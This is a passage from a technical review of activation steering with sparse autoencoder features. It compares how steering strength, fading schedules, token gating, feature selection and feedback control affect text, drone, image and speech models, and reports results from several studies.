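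To search more systematically, he added the decoder direction at coefficients from 0 to 14 while the model answered 50 instructions. He scored the replies on AxBench's three ratings, each from 0 to 2, with the tower as the concept, and took the harmonic mean of the ratings. A plain average would have favoured the unsteered model, which scores almost perfectly on two of the three.

Below a coefficient of 5, the model behaved almost as if unsteered. Between 5 and 10, it began to mention the tower, but fluency and instruction following dropped fairly abruptly at around 7 to 9. Above 10, it mentioned the tower less as its replies turned into strings such as "E E E E E". The highest usable strength was at most about twice the lowest. The harmonic mean peaked at 8.5, slightly more than half the typical length of the activation vector, but the curve was noisy, so the true peak could lie nearby.

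On a larger set of 400 instructions, steering at 8.5 gave average ratings of 1.03 for the tower, 1.35 for instruction following and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of the three ratings averaged 0.44, compared with 1.67 for an unsteered model with a system prompt telling it to always mention the Eiffel Tower. Since the lowest harmonic mean above zero is 1, at least 56% of the steered replies must have scored zero on at least one rating.

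Louapre then clamped the feature to 8.5 instead of adding 8.5. Clamping increased mentions of the tower without harming fluency or instruction following, whereas Wu and colleagues had found that adding worked better in Gemma. Louapre suggests that clamping might overcome other features that suppress the concept. But if the clamped activation can't be negative to begin with, clamping never increases it by more than adding the same number would. Where the feature is already at its maximum of 4.77, clamping adds only 3.73, while additive steering adds 8.5 and brings the total to 13.27. Clamping seems at least as likely to have helped by avoiding that overshoot, since the model stops mentioning the tower once its text breaks down.

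Repetition caused much of the loss of fluency, so he also changed the sampling settings. He halved the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens rarer, and applied a repetition penalty, which lowers the logits of tokens already generated. Together, these changes improved fluency and instruction following without reducing mentions of the tower. They could raise the upper end of the usable range, because repetition limits it here. But he applied them at only one steering strength, so the range might not have changed. Wu and colleagues decided against a repetition penalty in AxBench because it often doesn't reflect how people normally use a model.

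Steering several features at once helped only a little. Louapre found 19 Eiffel Tower features and kept eight from four middle layers. Trying every combination of eight strengths would have taken too long, so he used Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new combination to test using a statistical model fitted to the earlier results. He scaled the strengths he searched in proportion to each feature's layer number.

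Using two or eight features improved fluency and instruction following, slightly reduced mentions of the tower, and raised the harmonic mean only marginally. The search may have missed the best combination because the scores were noisy. The features may also be redundant, because the ones in layers 15 and 19 respond most strongly to several of the same texts.

The strength search in this study finds a good strength within a narrow range but doesn't widen the range. Additive edits bypass Top-K selection, so it can't explain why the range is narrow.

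### Fading the push as the text grows

The experiments above apply the same strength at every token. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, instead starts with a strong push and lets it fade:

$$\alpha_t = \alpha\left(\frac{1}{1+\omega t}\right)^k$$

Here $t$ counts generated tokens from zero, and ω and $k$ control how quickly the strength falls. With α = 400 and ω = 0.5, the strengths are:

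| Token $t$ | $k$ = 3 | $k$ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 1 | 119 | 79 |
| 2 | 50 | 25 |
| 4 | 15 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 0.6 |

After adding the push, Xie usually rescales the activation vector to its original length. A strong push then turns the vector without lengthening it.

Xie aimed to make two Gemma-2 models solve arithmetic word problems step by step. To find a suitable feature, Xie compared prompts with and without worked examples and looked for features that were strongly active only when the examples were present. At a constant strength of 600, Gemma-2-2B repeated the word "Since" indefinitely. A constant strength of 200 preserved some accuracy but gave poor results.

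Fading worked better. The table shows accuracy on two sets of word problems, GSM8K and SVAMP, and counts a reply as correct if the right number appears anywhere in it:

| Method | Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B, SVAMP | Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | Gemma-2-9B, SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 5.8% | 39.7% | 22.4% | 64.7% |
| SAE feature, fading | 18.9% | 43.5% | 52.2% | 70.8% |
| One added word, no steering | 18.4% | 44.2% | 51.6% | 68.3% |
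| Difference of means | 13.0% | 42.2% | 58.7% | 56.0% |
| Eight worked examples in the prompt | 27.3% | 48.5% | 69.7% | 80.6% |

The added word was "Since" for the smaller model and "to" for the larger one. It came within about 2.5 percentage points of the SAE feature in every column. Xie concludes that steering works much like adding a guiding word to the prompt. The strong initial push probably determines how the solution begins, and the model then continues from there almost unaided.

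Results depended on the speed of fading. On Gemma-2-9B, $k$ = 1 and $k$ = 2 gave worse results, while $k$ = 3 was best for GSM8K and $k$ = 4 for SVAMP. The table reports the best scores from this search, so they probably overstate the method's performance somewhat.

Fading suits behaviour that depends on a good start. Xie kept the strength constant at 200 for formatting instructions, which have to be followed throughout the text. One feature made 81.6% of Gemma-2-9B-it's replies fully uppercase, compared with 70.1% when the prompt asked for capitals. For JSON replies, the best SAE feature reached only 43.9%, compared with 97.6% for a difference-of-means vector.

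A fading push extends the usable range in one sense, because it can start at a strength that would destroy the text if it continued. But if its main effect is to choose an opening word, the method is more like a switch than a dial. A test of graded control would vary the starting strength, keep the rate of fading fixed, and measure how much step-by-step reasoning appears.

### Steering only some of the tokens

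Another approach is to keep the strength fixed and vary how many tokens receive the push. In *Right Token, Right Time*, the edit is

$$x'_t = x_t + g_t\,\alpha\, v, \qquad g_t \in \{0, 1\},$$

where the gate $g_t$ turns steering on or off at each token. The direction $v$ combines the decoder directions of ten SAE features that are more active on examples of the behaviour than on neutral text. The researcher sets a budget, the share of tokens to steer, and the gate decides which tokens those are.

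Eshraghi and colleagues propose two gates. The first, Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), measures how far each token's activation vector already points in the desired direction and steers only the tokens where this alignment falls below a threshold.

The second gate, Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), also takes recent tokens into account. At each token, it works as follows:

1. It expresses the current alignment, $a_t$, as a number of standard deviations above or below its typical value.
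2. It computes the shortfall from a target level, $e_t = 0.75 - a_t$.
3. It updates a running average of the shortfall, $\bar{e}_t = 0.8\,\bar{e}_{t-1} + 0.2\,e_t$, which mostly reflects the last five tokens.
4. It steers the token with probability $p_t = p_0 + e_t + 0.2\,\bar{e}_t$, cut off at 0 and 1.

The constant $p_0$ keeps the total number of steered tokens close to the budget. With these settings, the current token matters far more than the history. A shortfall of 0.5 adds 0.52 to the probability if earlier tokens were on target, and 0.60 if the shortfall has lasted for some time. The probability goes from 0 to 1 as alignment changes by about one standard deviation, so CLABS behaves much like a slightly smoothed threshold.

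Eshraghi and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B away from toxic text and towards fear or sadness. All gates used the same steering direction and strength. At the smallest budgets, CFP and CLABS shifted the behaviour two to three times as much as gates that picked tokens at random or by the model's uncertainty. For the two emotions, steering about half the tokens with CLABS had 89% to 92% of the effect of steering all of them.

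The gates also did less damage to the text. When Gemma-2-2B answered general instructions while steered away from toxicity, its perplexity rose much more slowly with the budget under CFP and CLABS:

| Share of tokens steered | Random gate | CFP | CLABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25.6 | 23.1 | 22.8 |
| 50% | 30.2 | 24.5 | 23.9 |
| 80% | 39.9 | 27.8 | 26.5 |

Perplexity was 23.0 without steering and 41.2 when every token was steered. Two language models judged the replies and preferred those steered with CFP or CLABS to unsteered ones at every budget. This did not hold for fear, which tends to make replies stray from the question. With 80% of tokens steered towards fear, the judges preferred CLABS replies to unsteered ones in only about 41% to 43% of comparisons, although CLABS replies were still more fluent than those from other gates.

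An ablation tested the value of memory. At a budget of 50%, steering with a constant probability reduced Gemma's toxicity score by 0.12. Using only the current shortfall reduced it by 0.21, and adding the running average reduced it by 0.24. The standard deviation across runs was 0.02, so choosing tokens by alignment clearly helps, but memory adds little.

Eshraghi and colleagues also prove that the CLABS feedback loop is stable for suitable settings, so the average alignment settles at a fixed level instead of drifting or oscillating. That level is near the target but usually not equal to it. The proof assumes that each push shifts the next token's alignment by a fixed amount and that $p_t$ stays strictly between 0 and 1. The second condition may often fail with the settings used in the experiments. If alignment were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, at most about 38% of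 tokens would fall within a band one standard deviation wide.

Raising the budget can make a whole reply gradually less toxic, even though each token gets either the full edit or none, because the effect is averaged over the reply's tokens. This is useful where only the overall tone matters, but a single decisive token, such as the first word of a refusal, is still either fully edited or left unchanged.

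It's less clear whether gating is better than turning down the strength. Compared with steering every token at full strength, steering half of them at full strength should cause about half the damage. Under the earlier theory of small edits, steering every token at half strength should cause only a quarter of the damage, for about the same total steering. Random gating should therefore do worse than steering every token more weakly. CFP and CLABS could do better than both, because they select tokens that need steering more. Eshraghi and colleagues did not test weaker steering on every token, so their results don't establish whether gating widens the usable range.

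### Adjusting the edit by feedback

CLABS responds to an internal measure of alignment and can only turn a fixed push on or off. CLAE, a method from robotics, chooses the size of each edit and learns from how the robots behave. In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026) applied it to a trained neural network that flies small four-rotor drones to their goals without hitting obstacles or each other. CLAE leaves the network's weights unchanged.

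They first train an SAE with an L1 penalty on a layer of the network whose activation vector has only 30 entries. For each new behaviour, they then pick the features whose activations correlate most consistently with a relevant measurement, such as the drone's velocity. While the drone is flying, each step goes through the same loop:

1. The SAE encodes the current activation vector.
2. A small second network, the steering policy, looks at the drone's situation, the selected features and the previous edit. It outputs a multiplier $m_j$ and an offset $c_j$ for each selected feature.
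3. CLAE changes each selected activation to $z'_j = m_j z_j + c_j$ and leaves the others as they are.
4. The decoder turns the edited code back into an activation vector, which replaces the original one.
5. The unchanged later layers compute the rotor commands. The drone moves, and its new situation becomes the input for the next step.

The steering policy learns by trial and error in a simulator, with rewards for the desired behaviour and penalties for crashes. Multipliers can range from 0.5 to 10 and offsets from −0.1 to 0.1. Unlike the clamping method described earlier, CLAE doesn't add back the reconstruction error, but inserting an unedited reconstruction hardly affected the drones' performance.

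Das and colleagues tested three behaviours with eight simulated drones: following a changing target velocity, flying in square formations of four, and avoiding surveillance cameras. Each result is an average over 1,000 environments. The last column gives the share of runs without a collision, in the order of the three behaviours:

| Edit | Velocity error (m/s) | Formation error | Camera sightings per run | Runs without a collision |
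|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.322 | 0.280 | 3,597 | 99.0%, 99.5%, 99.1% |
| One decoder direction at fixed strength | 0.305 | 0.466 | Not tested | 99.0%, 22.3%, not tested |
| Multipliers only | 0.318 | 0.276 | 3,453 | 98.8%, 99.2%, 97.0% |
| Offsets only | 0.129 | 0.096 | 1,261 | 80.6%, 76.4%, 45.8% |
| Multipliers and offsets (CLAE) | 0.085 | 0.086 | 1,151 | 98.7%, 98.5%, 96.5% |

Multipliers alone barely changed the behaviour, perhaps partly because a multiplier has no effect on an inactive feature. Offsets alone produced most of the desired change but caused many more collisions. Only using both together improved all three behaviours while keeping the drones about as safe as before. The experiments don't show why adding multipliers restored safety, though multipliers do make the size of an edit depend on how active each feature already is.

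The velocity test is good evidence of graded control, because the target is a continuous quantity that changes during the flight. With the steering policy, the drones' error in following the target fell to about a quarter of its original value. A fixed edit along one decoder direction reduced the error by only 5%. However, the user sets only the target velocity in this test, and the steering policy computes the edit. The results don't show how behaviour varies with the strength of a fixed edit.

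Feedback worked poorly without the SAE. When the steering policy edited all 30 entries of the activation vector directly, the formation error rose to 0.797 and only 12.7% of the drones reached their goals safely. A version with the same limits on multipliers and offsets as CLAE, but a different probability distribution for choosing values within them, failed completely, so the limits alone don't explain why CLAE's edits stayed safe. Retraining the original network for formation flight gave an error of 0.199, more than twice CLAE's, and caused more collisions.

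Das and colleagues also ran the formation task on four real drones without further training. The complete system, including the SAE, ran on each drone's own microcontroller 100 times per second.

CLAE chooses a suitable edit for each moment, so it can succeed even when no fixed strength works in every situation. It doesn't widen the range of any one fixed edit. The same idea might help with the Eiffel Tower feature, whose best strength differed from prompt to prompt, but training the steering policy would require a reliable score for the model's replies. Each new behaviour also needs its own steering policy, and Das and colleagues offer no guarantee that the edited system stays stable or safe.

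## Choosing and combining features to steer

Before setting a steering strength, a researcher has to choose which features to steer. Many methods rank all features by a relevance score and steer with the k highest-scoring ones, whatever activation rule the SAE uses. The choice of k affects the model's response because each added feature changes the steering vector.

### Steering with the k best features

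Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, tested whether the highest-scoring features really are the best ones to steer with. The methods they examined compare two sets of texts, such as non-toxic and toxic sentences, and build the vector

$$v = \sum_{i \in F^+} \bar z_i^{+}\, d_i \;-\; \sum_{i \in F^-} \bar z_i^{-}\, d_i .$$

$F^+$ contains the selected features more active on the positive texts, and $F^-$ contains those more active on the negative texts. $\bar z_i$ is feature $i$'s average activation on the texts in question. The researcher then adds $\lambda v$ to the activation vector. A feature ranked just below the top k contributes nothing to $v$.

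The four methods differ in how they score features. Diffmean uses the difference in average activation, SAIF uses the difference in how often the feature is active, and STA uses both. SpARE uses the mutual information between the feature's activation and the model's behaviour. Liu and colleagues applied them to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B on three tasks: answering from a supplied text that contradicts what the model has learned, writing positive film reviews, and avoiding toxic language.

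Liu and colleagues raised k from 100 to 1,500 in steps of 100. Success usually rose quickly at first and then levelled off or fell, and no method improved steadily. They infer that lower-ranked features add little or work against the goal. But the formula doesn't rescale $v$, so adding features at the same λ also changes the size of the push, and k partly controls steering strength. With Diffmean on Llama-2-7B, the non-toxicity rate became abnormally high because the model no longer produced meaningful text.

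In another test they fixed k at 100, kept the top 50 features and drew the other 50 at random from roughly ranks 50 to 150. Some of the 32 random sets beat the ordinary top 100. With that many sets, a few could score higher because of noise in the evaluation, which weakens this evidence against the ranking.

### Adding similar features

SAEs often split a broad concept into several narrower features, and a score may rank some of these highly and others poorly. Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection (NIFS), the remedy that Liu and colleagues propose, looks for the ones that the ranking missed:

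1. It takes the 2k highest-scoring features as a pool.
2. It makes the highest-ranked feature a core feature and adds the β features in the pool whose decoder directions are most similar to it.
3. It continues down the ranking until it has k features in total.
4. It multiplies each neighbour's weight by its highest cosine similarity to any core feature.

With k = 100 and β = 3, this gives 25 core features and 75 neighbours, if no neighbour comes up twice. A neighbour with a similarity of 0.2 gets a fifth of its usual weight.

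NIFS raised the success rate in all 24 combinations of model, scoring method and task, but the median gain was only about 1.2 percentage points. Fluency barely changed. For toxicity, the share of non-toxic outputs changed as follows:

| Scoring method | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Diffmean | 80.8% → 85.3% | 73.8% → 73.8% |
| SAIF | 73.1% → 74.6% | 72.9% → 73.3% |
| STA | 72.3% → 74.5% | 73.7% → 74.4% |
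| SpARE | 76.6% → 77.8% | 71.3% → 75.5% |

Liu and colleagues tuned β separately for each task, and the original methods have no such parameter, so the extra tuning may account for part of these small gains. A control experiment on Gemma-2-2B gives better evidence that similarity matters. Replacing the neighbours with random features from the pool lowered success by 2 to 6 points, to below that of ordinary top-k selection. (The success rates for ordinary selection in this control don't match those in the main results, so only the differences within it are informative.)

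NIFS also depends on the original ranking. For toxicity, one core feature responded to frustration and anger, and its neighbours responded to profanity and strong negative emotions. Another core feature responded to medical test results, and its closest listed neighbour responded to punctuation marks.

The study tuned k and β but reports no sweep of the steering strength λ, so it doesn't show whether NIFS makes control more gradual. Because NIFS shrinks the weights of most features, some of the gain could come from a better overall steering strength.

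### Features that detect and features that act

A feature may rank highly because it detects a concept in the input, yet have little effect on the output. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measure these two roles separately in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. They first list the 20 tokens that a feature most promotes, using the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix directly to the feature's decoder direction.

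The input score measures how well this list matches the text that activates the feature. It is the share of strongly activating passages in which the feature peaks on a token from the list.

For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral opening "In my experience,". They then take whichever token on the list now ranks highest among the model's predictions and compute

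$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}},$$

where $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For a highly ranked token the first factor is almost 1, so the output score is close to the probability that the steered model gives it.

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B was most active on forms of the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of almost zero. Steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 that promoted "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When steered with it at a suitable strength, the model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

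Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores, and those in the last third tended to have high output scores. The few features with both often promoted words that go with their top token instead of the token itself. For example, a feature whose top token was "contact" made the model repeat "lenses".

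They then steered from 50 neutral openings and counted how many tokens from a feature's list appeared in each 20-token completion. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 tokens for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. This test is partly circular because the output score and the measure of success are both based on the same list.

AxBench, which has a language model judge the replies, is a more independent test. Arad and colleagues used Gemma-2-9B-it, the instruction-tuned version, and discarded features below a range of output-score thresholds. The last three rows are Wu and colleagues' published results, including LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small number of additional weights:

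| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score ≥ 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| SAE, output score ≥ 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score ≥ 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| SAE, published | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| LoRA, published | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Prompting, published | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Filtering raised the score by 86% in layer 20 and 21% in layer 31 compared with Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered run. The two- to threefold gain they describe is relative to the published SAE scores.

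They suggest that their unfiltered scores were higher than the published ones because they sampled different instructions or because the judge is unstable. The order of averaging probably contributed too, because they averaged each rating over a concept's replies before taking the harmonic mean, whereas AxBench takes the harmonic mean for each reply separately. Suppose one reply expresses the concept in gibberish and another is fluent but ignores the concept. Both score zero in AxBench, but their averaged ratings give a score above zero.

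Filtering also changes which concepts the test includes. AxBench pairs each concept with one feature, so discarding a feature removes its concept from the SAE average, while the published averages for LoRA and prompting cover all concepts. Filtering helps identify features that will steer well, but it doesn't help with a concept whose only known feature has a low output score.

Arad and colleagues followed AxBench in reporting only the score at the best of 14 strengths, so their results don't show how a feature's effect grows with strength.

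### Choosing features with labelled text

Jørgensen and Hansen use labelled data to find a feature for a concept. Their labels are the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. They count a feature as predicting a tag if it is active on more than a certain share of a post's tokens. They then match features to tags by F1 score, with an adjustment that makes common and rare tags comparable. The F1 score is high only if the feature detects most posts with the tag and few without it. They remove tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with an output score below 0.001, then keep the best matches.

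Clamping features chosen this way in Gemma-2-9B-it came close to LoRA's published AxBench score and matched it for several of the 11 forums. Prompting still scored higher. Steering took place in layers 17 and 32 and used SAEs with about 131,000 features, of which only around 10 were active per token.

LoRA's score isn't directly comparable because Jørgensen and Hansen took it from Wu and colleagues, who had tested LoRA on different concepts. A tag such as "baseball" is also simpler than many of the feature labels in AxBench, and prompting, like steering, scored higher with the tags. But simpler labels don't explain the whole improvement. Steered replies expressed the concept almost as well as prompted ones with the tags, but clearly less well with the original labels. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both kept their original labels.

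Dropping the output-score requirement made only a modest difference. Most of the features that Jørgensen and Hansen had chosen for detecting a topic also influenced the output, although Arad and colleagues found that features rarely do both. The two studies measure detection differently, so a feature can track the topic of a whole post and still have a low input score if the words that activate it aren't the words it promotes.

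AxBench scores can also misrepresent the quality of control. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered a feature for alcohol and asked for "good evening" in French, the model answered correctly and then warned against excessive drinking. The judge gave this reply 1.5 out of 2. In another case, the judge found no sign of Spain in a reply that contained a code comment in Spanish.

The method did not transfer easily to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer well with the Llama Scope SAEs. Those SAEs were trained with Top-K, but the language model differed too, so the failure can't be attributed to the selection rule. For Gemma, they tried 20 clamped values per feature, chose the best by cross-validation, and reported the score at that value, so the strength-response curve is again unknown.

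### Building a vector for a chosen effect

Steering with a feature's decoder direction assumes that this direction is the best way to produce the feature's concept. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) measure each direction's effects. They steer Gemma-2-2B, run the generated text through an SAE, and compare the average feature activations with those for unsteered text.

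A feature's measured effects sometimes differ from its label. One feature is active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", but steering with it makes the model write the digits of years.

Their method, SAE-Targeted Steering (SAE-TS), learns to predict these effects. Chalnev and colleagues measured 50,000 steering vectors and fitted a linear map

$$\hat y = xM + b,$$

where $x$ is a steering vector of length 1 and $\hat y$ is the predicted change in each of 16,384 features. The column $M_j$ shows how every direction in activation space affects feature $j$. To target that feature, they use

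$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j\rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb\rVert}$$

and rescale the result to length 1. The first term is the direction with the largest predicted effect on feature $j$. The second removes the direction associated with $b$, the changes that occur whatever the steering vector.

The first term doesn't explicitly account for side effects on other features, but the training data do so indirectly. Chalnev and colleagues scaled every measured vector until it raised the model's cross-entropy by 0.5. Suppose direction A raises the target feature by 0.05 per unit and reaches that limit at 80 units, while direction B raises it by 0.08 per unit but reaches the limit at 25. The recorded effects are 4 for A and 2 for B, so the fitted map favours A, which does less damage for the same effect. Using the pseudoinverse of $M$ to cancel the predicted side effects explicitly worked much worse.

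They tested nine topics by adding each vector at every token as the model continued the words "I think". A language model rated topic and coherence, and they multiplied the two ratings after scaling them to lie between 0 and 1. The table gives the highest product at any strength:

| Model and topic | SAE feature | Difference of means | SAE-TS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, London | 0.006 | 0.048 | 0.538 |
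| Gemma-2-2B, weddings | 0.263 | 0.177 | 0.543 |
| Gemma-2-2B, average of nine | 0.129 | 0.217 | 0.360 |
| Gemma-2-9B, average of nine | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.338 |

On the larger model, difference of means beat SAE-TS on four topics and roughly tied on one. That model's SAE had no feature specific to London, so Chalnev and colleagues combined features for large cities, cities in general and the United Kingdom. Louapre's combinations of Eiffel Tower features barely improved on using a single feature.

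Unlike the studies above, this one plots results over a range of strengths. On the smaller model, SAE-TS beat the other methods on seven topics across a wide range of strengths. As strength increased, the London rating rose above 0.9, while the wedding rating peaked at about 0.75 and then fell. The ordinary London feature never made the model mention London, even at high strengths. A wrong steering direction can therefore produce a flat strength-response curve even without a selection rule.

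SAE-TS still had an upper limit on useful steering strength. When steering toward London, a strength of 100 worked best, and above 160 the model wrote almost exclusively about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London. The experiments used JumpReLU SAEs, and Chalnev and colleagues left Top-K SAEs to future work.

### Weighting features by their predicted effect

Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, also predicts effects, but calculates them from the SAE's weights instead of measuring generated text. The method, DESSIRT, describes a set of texts by the probability that each feature is active. If feature $i$ is active with probability $p_i$ in the current texts and $q_i$ in the target texts, the difference between them is

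$$j_i = H\!\left(\tfrac{p_i+q_i}{2}\right) - \tfrac12 H(p_i) - \tfrac12 H(q_i),$$

where $H(p) = -p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event. This is the Jensen-Shannon divergence for one feature, and DESSIRT tries to reduce its sum over all features.

For a small edit $\alpha v$, Morise approximates the change in probability by

$$\frac{dp_i}{d\alpha} \approx \beta\, p_i(1-p_i)\,(w_i \cdot v),$$

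where $w_i$ is the feature's encoder row and β an unknown constant. The formula predicts that features that are almost always or almost never active respond least.

The most useful feature to steer may not be the one whose activation rate differs most between the current and target cases. Suppose feature C is active in 50% of the current cases and 60% of the target cases, and feature D in 1% and 15%. D's rate differs more, but a small push on C's pre-activation reduces the divergence more than twice as much as the same push on D's.

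DESSIRT gives each selected feature a continuous weight $\omega_i$, which can be negative, and sets $v=\sum_i \omega_i d_i$. With second-order terms included, the predicted change in divergence is

$$t^\top \omega + \tfrac12\, \omega^\top Q\, \omega, \qquad \text{with its minimum at } \omega = -Q^{-1}t .$$

Here $t$ gives each feature's immediate effect, and $Q$ describes how that effect changes as the edit grows and how the features overlap. If two features each have $t=-1$ and $Q$ has ones on its diagonal, the best weight for each is 1 without overlap and 0.56 with an overlap of 0.8. The method adds features one at a time, recalculates all the weights, and rejects candidates whose predicted departure from a reference set of texts exceeds a chosen limit.

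Morise tested DESSIRT by having Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write a question about a given topic and steering it towards one of seven types. The share of questions of the target type rose with α for all seven, while fluency and format eventually deteriorated. The table shows the best shares for five of the types, choosing steering settings that kept the average format rating at 4.5 out of 5 or higher. The baseline ranks features by the difference in their average activations relative to their variance:

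| Type of question | DESSIRT | Baseline | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 44.0% | 38.5% | 85.5% |
| Scope | 49.5% | 72.5% | 37.5% |
| Consequences | 97.0% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Evidence | 85.0% | 49.0% | 54.5% |
| Alternatives | 89.5% | 57.0% | 77.0% |

This SAE uses Top-K with k = 256, which doesn't fit the theory exactly. The approximation treats each feature's probability as a smooth function of its own pre-activation, but under Top-K the probability also depends on the competing features. Averaging over many tokens may make the approximation reasonable. Any error affects only the choice of weights, because the steering is additive.

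To see how later layers respond, Morise edited a single token position in layer 16 at a range of strengths and measured the divergence from the target in five layers. The divergence followed a smooth, roughly parabolic curve and reached its minimum at similar strengths in all five. The smooth response is consistent with Guo and colleagues' results for small edits.

A safety experiment used ten features at only one strength, α = 2. A first-order version of DESSIRT, which ignores $Q$, got the best overall safety ratings of the steering methods on prompts designed to bypass the model's safeguards. Four of its ten features responded to harmful content or to explicit compliance or refusal. The other six responded to phrases such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing", and a researcher looking for safety-related labels would probably not have chosen them.

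## Continuous control in image, music and speech models

Smile width, vocal pitch and musical tempo vary continuously, so they test graded control more directly than text that a classifier labels as either showing a behaviour or not. Several studies have steered image, speech and music models with Top-K SAEs and found mostly smooth responses. These results count against the claim that Top-K makes steering all-or-nothing only if the steering strength passes through the selection rule.

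### A slider for faces

Adding "with a big smile" to an image generator's prompt doesn't let the user choose how big the smile is, and it often changes the person's face too. Earlier slider methods trained a separate module for each attribute. *All-in-One Slider for Attribute Manipulation in Diffusion Models* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead trains one SAE for all attributes.

Their image generator, SDXL, uses two text encoders to turn a prompt into embeddings that guide the image. They collected 52,000 prompts covering 52 facial attributes, took the embeddings from a layer near the end of each encoder and joined them into vectors with 2,048 entries. They trained a Top-K SAE with 32,768 features and k = 128 on these vectors. To adjust an attribute, they use the formula from Kim and Ghadiyaram's image experiments. They encode a short text that names the attribute, multiply its Top-K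 code by λ and add the decoded result to the prompt's embedding. Because λ scales the code after selection, this is additive steering, and any abrupt change in the image must arise later in the model.

Ye and colleagues measured how evenly a face changes as edit strength increases. Using software that locates facial landmarks, they recorded how many pixels the landmarks in the edited region moved at each strength and fitted a straight line to the results. They did the same for Concept Sliders, which trains a small set of extra weights for each attribute, and AttributeControl, which learns a separate direction for each attribute. Landmark movement increased monotonically for all three methods. The straight-line fits explained nearly all of the variation, with an R² of 0.973 for their method, 0.966 for Concept Sliders and 0.962 for AttributeControl.

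These differences are too small to rank the methods with confidence. R² is also a lenient test of graded control, as some idealised curves show:

| Shape of the strength-response curve | R² of a straight-line fit |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.00 |
| Flat for the first fifth of the range, then a straight rise | 0.98 |
| Effect grows with the square of the strength | 0.94 |
| No effect in the first half, full effect in the second | 0.75 |

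An R² of 0.973 rules out a simple on/off switch but not a modest dead zone. Facial landmarks also measure only geometry, so they can't show whether makeup or skin tone changes evenly.

At λ = 0.15 the edits were too weak. At 0.30, toward the upper end of the usable range, the attribute was more visible but the person was harder to recognise. The loss of likeness was greatest for age, which Ye and colleagues think is more closely tied to identity. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because a much older face looks less like the original.

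The SAE's main contribution is probably a cleaner direction. When Ye and colleagues skipped the SAE and added λ times the raw embedding of the attribute text, the edit was just as linear in λ, but the average identity score fell from 0.70 to 0.50 and the rating for overall edit quality fell from 4.20 to 3.99 out of 5. The two edits may have differed in size, which could explain part of the gap.

Some attributes have no natural intermediate state. Ye and colleagues' additional examples show smiles and ageing as gradual sequences, but glasses and hats as before-and-after pairs. An image can switch from no glasses to glasses even though the embedding changes smoothly, much as the label in Flovik's image classifier switched while its logits changed gradually.

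### Concept Steerers without Top-K

In Kim and Ghadiyaram's *Concept Steerers* experiments, the share of images containing nudity fell steadily as they strengthened the edit. The main text defines the SAE's encoder with Top-K, but they report in an appendix that they removed Top-K when steering. They therefore got this steady fall by scaling a code that included every positive activation, not just the 32 largest as the formula suggests.

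The falling share of nudity still shows that decoder directions learned under Top-K can produce partial effects, but it isn't evidence about steering with a Top-K code. Kim and Ghadiyaram removed Top-K because it may discard information needed to preserve image quality and remove the concept effectively, but they report no comparison of encoders with and without it. If they are right, the weak activations that Top-K deletes can matter when a researcher builds a steering vector from a whole code. Ye and colleagues kept Top-K, with four times as many active features, and still got smooth sliders.

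Kim and Ghadiyaram also varied photographic style. In a landscape picture, moving λ towards 1 with the concept "minimalist" simplified the image, while moving it towards −1 made it busier. With "zoomin, magnify", negative values zoomed out but also blurred the picture, so they didn't simply reverse the effect. These are selected examples, with no measurement of how evenly the style changed.

To check for side effects, Kim and Ghadiyaram asked 22 people to compare harmless images from the original model with versions steered away from nudity. The participants preferred the steered image in 44.7% of comparisons and the original in 44.9%, and chose neither in the rest. This suggests that steering does little unwanted damage, although harmless images contain little for the edit to remove. Kim and Ghadiyaram acknowledge that higher strengths sometimes change the identity of objects. In one scene,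 an edit meant to add winter also changed the style of a bench.

### Emotion in speech

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) steered IndexTTS2, a model that reads text aloud. Its transformer generates a sequence of speech tokens, and later stages turn them into sound. The researchers trained a Top-K SAE on one layer of the transformer, with 4,096 features and k = 32.

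To find features for an emotion, they generated the same sentences in the same voices with and without it. They counted the sentences in which each feature was active at least once and kept the six features with the largest increase. Steering then adds the same amount to each of the six at every token:

$$z'_j = z_j + \alpha$$

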